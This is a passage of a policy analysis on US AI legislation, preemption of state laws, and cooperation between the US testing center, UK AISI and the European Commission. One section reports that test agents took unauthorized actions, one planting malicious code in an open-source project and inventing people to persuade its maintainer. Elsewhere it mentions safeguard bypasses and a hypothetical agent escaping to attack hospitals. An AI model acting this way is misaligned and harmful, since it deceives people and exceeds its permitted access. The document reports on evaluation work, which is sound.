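Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a first hearing in November. He planned to recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December, which would help with the calendar but tie the uncontroversial bill on the Center to the fight over state law.

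### The dispute over state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. California, New York and Illinois have frontier model safety laws, which impose duties on developers that federal law currently doesn't. A federal act that preempted those laws and offered only voluntary testing would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. H.R. 9363 has no preemption clause, which helps explain the unanimous vote.

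In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission can preempt state law without Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is mostly right, although federal regulations can override state law when a statute authorizes them. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a frontier safety bill, which later died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

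For three years, the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on how developers build frontier models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Safety, labor and civil society groups criticized the preemption, and one advocacy group called it "a generational mistake." A safety group also told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

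The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of most state frontier laws. States would keep their rules on protecting minors, on companies that deploy AI, and on their own purchasing.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor, so that states could be stricter than the federal law but not weaker. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's generally gives 15 days. If the federal limit were also 15 days, a ceiling would preempt New York's rule but a floor would not. Applying a floor is harder when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as having a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. A court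 could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the two methods might give different answers. A good bill would specify which one to use.

Industry groups want one national set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group assumes. Its practical argument is better. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules burden smaller companies most, and that the real question is whether the country has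 a "harmonized national approach." This argument has less force for the FRONTIER Act, because hardly any small company trains models above 10^26 operations.

On the same panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest state protections. That might satisfy both sides better than a floor, since states have less reason to add rules if the federal ones are already strict. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states.

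The duties themselves are less disputed. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

### What had passed by December 2026

None of these bills had become law. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte said in late November that House Republicans still hoped to pass their AI bill, which would give the Center $100 million a year, before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Trahan was meanwhile reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte because he hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

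The annual defense bill was the most promising vehicle, because Congress passes it nearly every year. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law as part of a defense bill. The defense act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses, but this imposes no duty on developers who don't sell to the military.

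By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its defense bill for 2027 and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the final text on 1 December. The AI provisions that leaders of both parties were pushing to add would restrict chip exports to China, and no clause on evaluating frontier models had emerged as part of a deal.

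Bills that don't pass by 3 January expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan could probably avoid a ceiling on state laws by waiting until January, so she has little reason to accept one in December. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject such a ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

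In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills on frontier safety but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Trump could veto a bill with mandatory testing. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

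## Cooperating with foreign institutes

The Center can work with testing bodies abroad without any of these bills. It has done so since 2024, mostly with UK AISI, on non-binding terms. It can offer a foreign partner its methods, staff time and a share in joint tests, but it needs an American developer's consent to share that developer's unreleased model or confidential data.

### What the Center can promise

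NIST has long worked with its counterparts in other countries, and the law tasks it with keeping American measurement standards compatible with foreign ones. But an agency can't make a binding international agreement without first consulting the secretary of state (1 U.S.C. 112b), so institutes usually sign memoranda about what they "intend" to do. Since 2023, the executive branch has had to send Congress only those non-binding instruments that are likely to affect foreign policy significantly, or that leaders of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. A legislator who wants to read a memorandum can start with those committees.

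If UK AISI asks the Center for help with a model that an American developer hasn't released, the Center's legal authority to help depends on what UK AISI requests.

| Request | Main limit on sharing |
|---|---|
| Unclassified test questions and software written by the Center | Few limits, though software that contains working attacks may need an export check |
| Results for a Chinese model with published weights | The developer has no say, but US officials can still withhold them |
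| The Center's score for the unreleased model | The Center's agreement with the developer, and trade secret law if the score reveals something the developer supplied |
| The developer's description of a safeguard | Trade secret law, unless the developer consents |
| The model weights | The Center usually doesn't have them. Sending unpublished weights abroad is an export, which may need a license |
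| Results of a classified test | The agency that classified them has to approve |

The Atomic Energy Act further restricts the sharing of nuclear weapons data. It lets the government share Restricted Data with another country only under a special agreement. Britain has had one since 1958, but most of the Center's other partners have none.

The Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosures that the law doesn't authorize, and a non-binding memorandum is unlikely to count as authorization. A Center employee who emailed a developer's secrets to a British colleague could therefore be committing a crime. It's much simpler for the developer to sign an agreement with each institute and give both access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company did this.

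### The memorandum with Britain and the tests of 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts." The mention of contracts protects developers, whose agreements with the institutes may limit what either institute can share.

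A one-line description on the AI Security Institute's website goes a little further and lists "share model access" among the aims. But the institutes could only share access that a developer had agreed to give.

When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the Center in August 2024, the Center planned to give them feedback together with its British partner, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and the developers received the findings before they released the models.

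The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Run by | New Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | The Center | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
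| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (average progress toward the best human result) | The Center | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are small. On the Center's hacking challenges, the new Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best older model solved 14. The o1 result is a bit stronger. It solved 18, including every challenge that any of the older models had solved, so it beat the best of them on all four challenges where their results differed. If the two models were equally good, the chance of that would be

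(1/2)^4 = 1/16, or about 6%.

That is suggestive but far from conclusive. On UK AISI's challenges, by contrast, o1 scored ten points below the best older model. Either set of results alone would have given a government a misleading impression of o1, which is a good reason to run two sets of tests.

The scores also changed between the two reports. The new Sonnet scored 57% for improving other models in its own report. It was also one of the comparison models in the o1 report, but the best comparison score there was 49%. On the British hacking test, the best score among the same four models rose from 36% to 46%. The testers had probably changed how they ran the models, so scores shouldn't be compared across the two reports. OpenAI had also supplied a version of o1 with faults in how it used software tools, which the testers had to work around. NIST cautioned that a better-adapted version might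 have scored higher.

Both institutes found that they could usually get past the safeguards in the version of Sonnet they tested. They didn't report a similar test of o1. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models, while the Center published a summary of its own, so partners in a joint test don't have to publish the same things. The Center found that Sonnet did better on biology research questions with access to specialist software, and sometimes beat human experts.

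The work continued under President Trump. In September 2025 the two governments signed another non-binding memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which included cooperation between the Center and UK AISI on measurement, the abilities of advanced models and staff exchanges. The United States reportedly paused the deal that December over trade disputes. The institutes evidently kept working together, since they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

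### British access in 2026

UK AISI has to get American models from their developers, and in 2026 the US government began to interfere with this. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department's export order had cut off foreign users of both models.

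Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organizations.

Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

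That policy would fit Executive Order 14409, which lets the US government see a model before any "other trusted partner." *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, had described this as an exclusive preview. But the order has no rule about foreign institutes, and the National Cyber Director has no statutory power to stop a developer from sharing a model. The request worked as the one about GPT-5.6 had, because the company wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

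It's also not certain that the request was the only reason. UK AISI had recently reported that agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month, perhaps because American testers had already finished with it.

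The White House had a reasonable concern, because every additional tester is another place from which a model can leak or escape. The British tests had just shown what an agent can do when a tester leaves internet access on. But those tests also uncovered behavior that Anthropic needed to know about. Delaying such tests until after release would mean the developer learns of these problems when customers already have the model.

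The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. When asked how long the reversal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The 2024 memorandum contains nothing he could enforce if the White House reverses its policy again.

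### Credit for finding vulnerabilities

Transformer counted several vulnerabilities for UK AISI and none for the Center in system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models. It presented the count as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. Even if the count is right, it could have other explanations.

One explanation is that the institutes do different work. The vulnerabilities listed in system cards are usually ways around safeguards, and finding them takes repeated testing. OpenAI described in 2025 how UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, waited for the company to strengthen them and attacked again, with meetings about once a week from May to August. The Center puts much of its effort into measuring what models can do and assessing Chinese models. This work produces scores and comparisons, which a developer wouldn't list as vulnerabilities.

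Secrecy may also matter, because a flaw that the Center found in a classified test couldn't appear in a public report. The White House's pause on the Center's publications is a weaker explanation, because it reportedly covered the Center's own reports and wouldn't necessarily have stopped a developer from crediting the Center. British findings aren't all public either. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell Parliament which developers had given UK AISI early access, and said the government doesn't give "a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The cards are therefore an incomplete record for both institutes.

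In 2025 the Center's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. Anthropic says that both institutes tested several versions of its main defense against jailbreaks and helped the company find weaknesses. The Center's researchers may have tried to break Fable 5's safeguards and failed, in which case they would have no vulnerability to be credited with.

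The most likely explanation is that UK AISI, with its larger budget and staff, does more of the kind of testing that developers credit in system cards. We can't tell from this whether its testers are more skilled. A congressional committee could get a better answer by asking the Center how many vulnerabilities it reported to each developer and how many the developer fixed. The Center could give those numbers without describing any of the vulnerabilities.

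### The international network

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members may test models together and share results of their domestic evaluations "as appropriate," so each decides what to share.

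The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tried a joint exercise in October and November. They ran three standard benchmarks on the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. Meta had published the model's weights, so the institutes didn't need its permission to test it. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The aim was to learn how institutes in three countries could run the same test in the same way, so it mattered little that, as NIST acknowledged, leading models already scored near the top on some of the benchmarks. A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

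The United States became less enthusiastic about international statements on AI after the change of administration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it declined to sign a declaration that more than 60 countries supported, according to CIO Dive. The network continued with a narrower purpose. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the Center's name six months earlier.

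The members next met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, around the time they finished their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that it builds on existing publications, most notably NIST AI 800-2. Published methods are probably the Center's most lasting kind of influence abroad, because an evaluator in Nairobi or Tokyo can use them without access to an American model.

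In a companion article on how much evaluators should disclose, the Canadian institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as chemical weapons questions and details of successful jailbreaks. This would also be a sensible default for the Center if the White House let it resume publishing assessments.

#### The instruction to resist foreign regulation

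The Center's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." This makes it an awkward partner for the European Commission, which belongs to the network and enforces the EU's AI Act. If the Center helps write a better test for dangerous hacking ability, the Commission could use that test to build a case against an American company.

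There is no public sign that the Center has withheld its methods for this reason. The instruction leaves it some room, since not every foreign rule is burdensome and unnecessary, and a European regulator with poor tests might well impose worse rules than one with good tests. American participation also serves another of the Center's tasks, which is to help make NIST's methods the common standard. The instruction probably has more effect on what the network discusses. Members can agree more easily on how to score an agent than on what a government should do about a bad score. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for common global principles in September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme," according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

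### British and European legal powers

UK AISI has no more power over developers than the Center does, and it can't stop a release. Its influence comes from its expertise and its place in government. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In a House of Commons debate in May 2026, a minister said that existing rules cover AI where people use it, and that a new law lets the government bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then complained that the institute's testing hadn't prevented xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

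The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

| | The Center | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate a model without the developer's agreement | Only if its weights are public or it is open to customers | Same | Yes, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks |
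| Require changes or withdrawal | No | No | Yes |
| Fine the developer | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. A refusal is itself grounds for a fine. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be

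0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

The flat €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk." It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American reporting proposal of 2024. These providers must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

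The act applies only to models that companies put on the European market, wherever the companies are based, so a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. Mythos 5.1, for example, went only to American organizations at first. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models this way, and the US government can encourage them to do so. The act also doesn't require providers to get the Commission's approval before each release. Even a well-founded demand for access could conflict with American export controls if meeting it meant sending weights or unpublished source code to Brussels.

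A foreign regulator may be able to obtain information about an American model that no American evaluator can compel. The Center can't count on getting this information from the European Commission. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries' "regulatory authorities" if they have a confidentiality arrangement, but the Center isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify. The Federal Trade Commission or the Bureau of Industry and Security could probably qualify.

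The Center may also benefit because a developer that has run and documented tests for the Commission can give the Center the same records with little extra work. But a developer will tell the Center less if it expects the Center's results to reach a foreign regulator. An American official who wants to work with both developers and the Commission could share methods freely with the Commission and leave each company to provide its own information.

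### The international clause of H.R. 9363

The pending bill to establish the Center in law would give this cooperation a clearer basis. Under subsection (h) of the House Science Committee text, the Center's director "may share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with similar institutes in other countries, except those in a foreign adversary such as China.

The Center already does most of this, so the clause would mainly protect officials who might otherwise wonder whether they are allowed to. The clause wouldn't require cooperation, and a commerce secretary who disliked a foreign partner could still tell the director to stop. The clause also doesn't define a "similar" institute. UK AISI obviously qualifies, but the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is harder to classify because it both evaluates and regulates.

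This uncertainty matters because the bill's ban on using a developer's information to regulate it doesn't cover foreign governments. The Center would need the developer's consent to make the information public, but not to send it privately to another institute. The Trade Secrets Act would be the developer's remaining protection, but it allows disclosures that the law authorizes, and a government lawyer could argue that subsection (h) authorizes this one. Under that reading, the bill could let the Center pass a developer's secrets to a European regulator that can fine the developer.

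Congress probably doesn't intend this, and a court might well refuse to read a general permission to share "information" so broadly. A short amendment to the bill would settle the question by requiring the developer's written consent before the Center shares the developer's information abroad, and a promise from the foreign institute not to use it for regulation. A British institute could easily make that promise, but the European AI Office would find it much harder because its colleagues might need the same information for an investigation.

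Export and classification rules could also limit staff exchanges. A British researcher who spends a year at the Center is still a foreign national under export law, so access to unpublished weights could count as an export to Britain. The researcher would also need permission to see classified results. The bill does not override either set of rules, so visitors would probably work mostly on methods and public models.

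### The dialogue with China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. This diplomacy between rival governments has little in common with the Center's work with UK AISI.

The institutes in the network compare methods so that a score means the same thing in each country. Two of them sometimes test the same model, and they can rely on developers who have agreed to work with both. An incident channel doesn't require shared methods, joint testing or agreements with developers. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, officials in Washington could tell Beijing what was happening and that the attack wasn't deliberate, without revealing how the model works. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar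 purpose, and neither side had to let the other inspect its missiles.

The Center could still play a supporting role by advising American officials on whether a Chinese account of an incident is technically plausible, or by helping them agree with China on what counts as an incident. Its own work on Chinese AI is not cooperative, since it tests published models without asking their developers.

H.R. 9363 wouldn't prevent the dialogue, because its exception for adversary countries applies only to the Center's relations with similar institutes. The Center's nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research institutions launched in 2025. Under the bill, diplomats could discuss a dangerous incident with Chinese officials, but subsection (h) would not authorize the Center's director to work with the association on a test to prevent another one.
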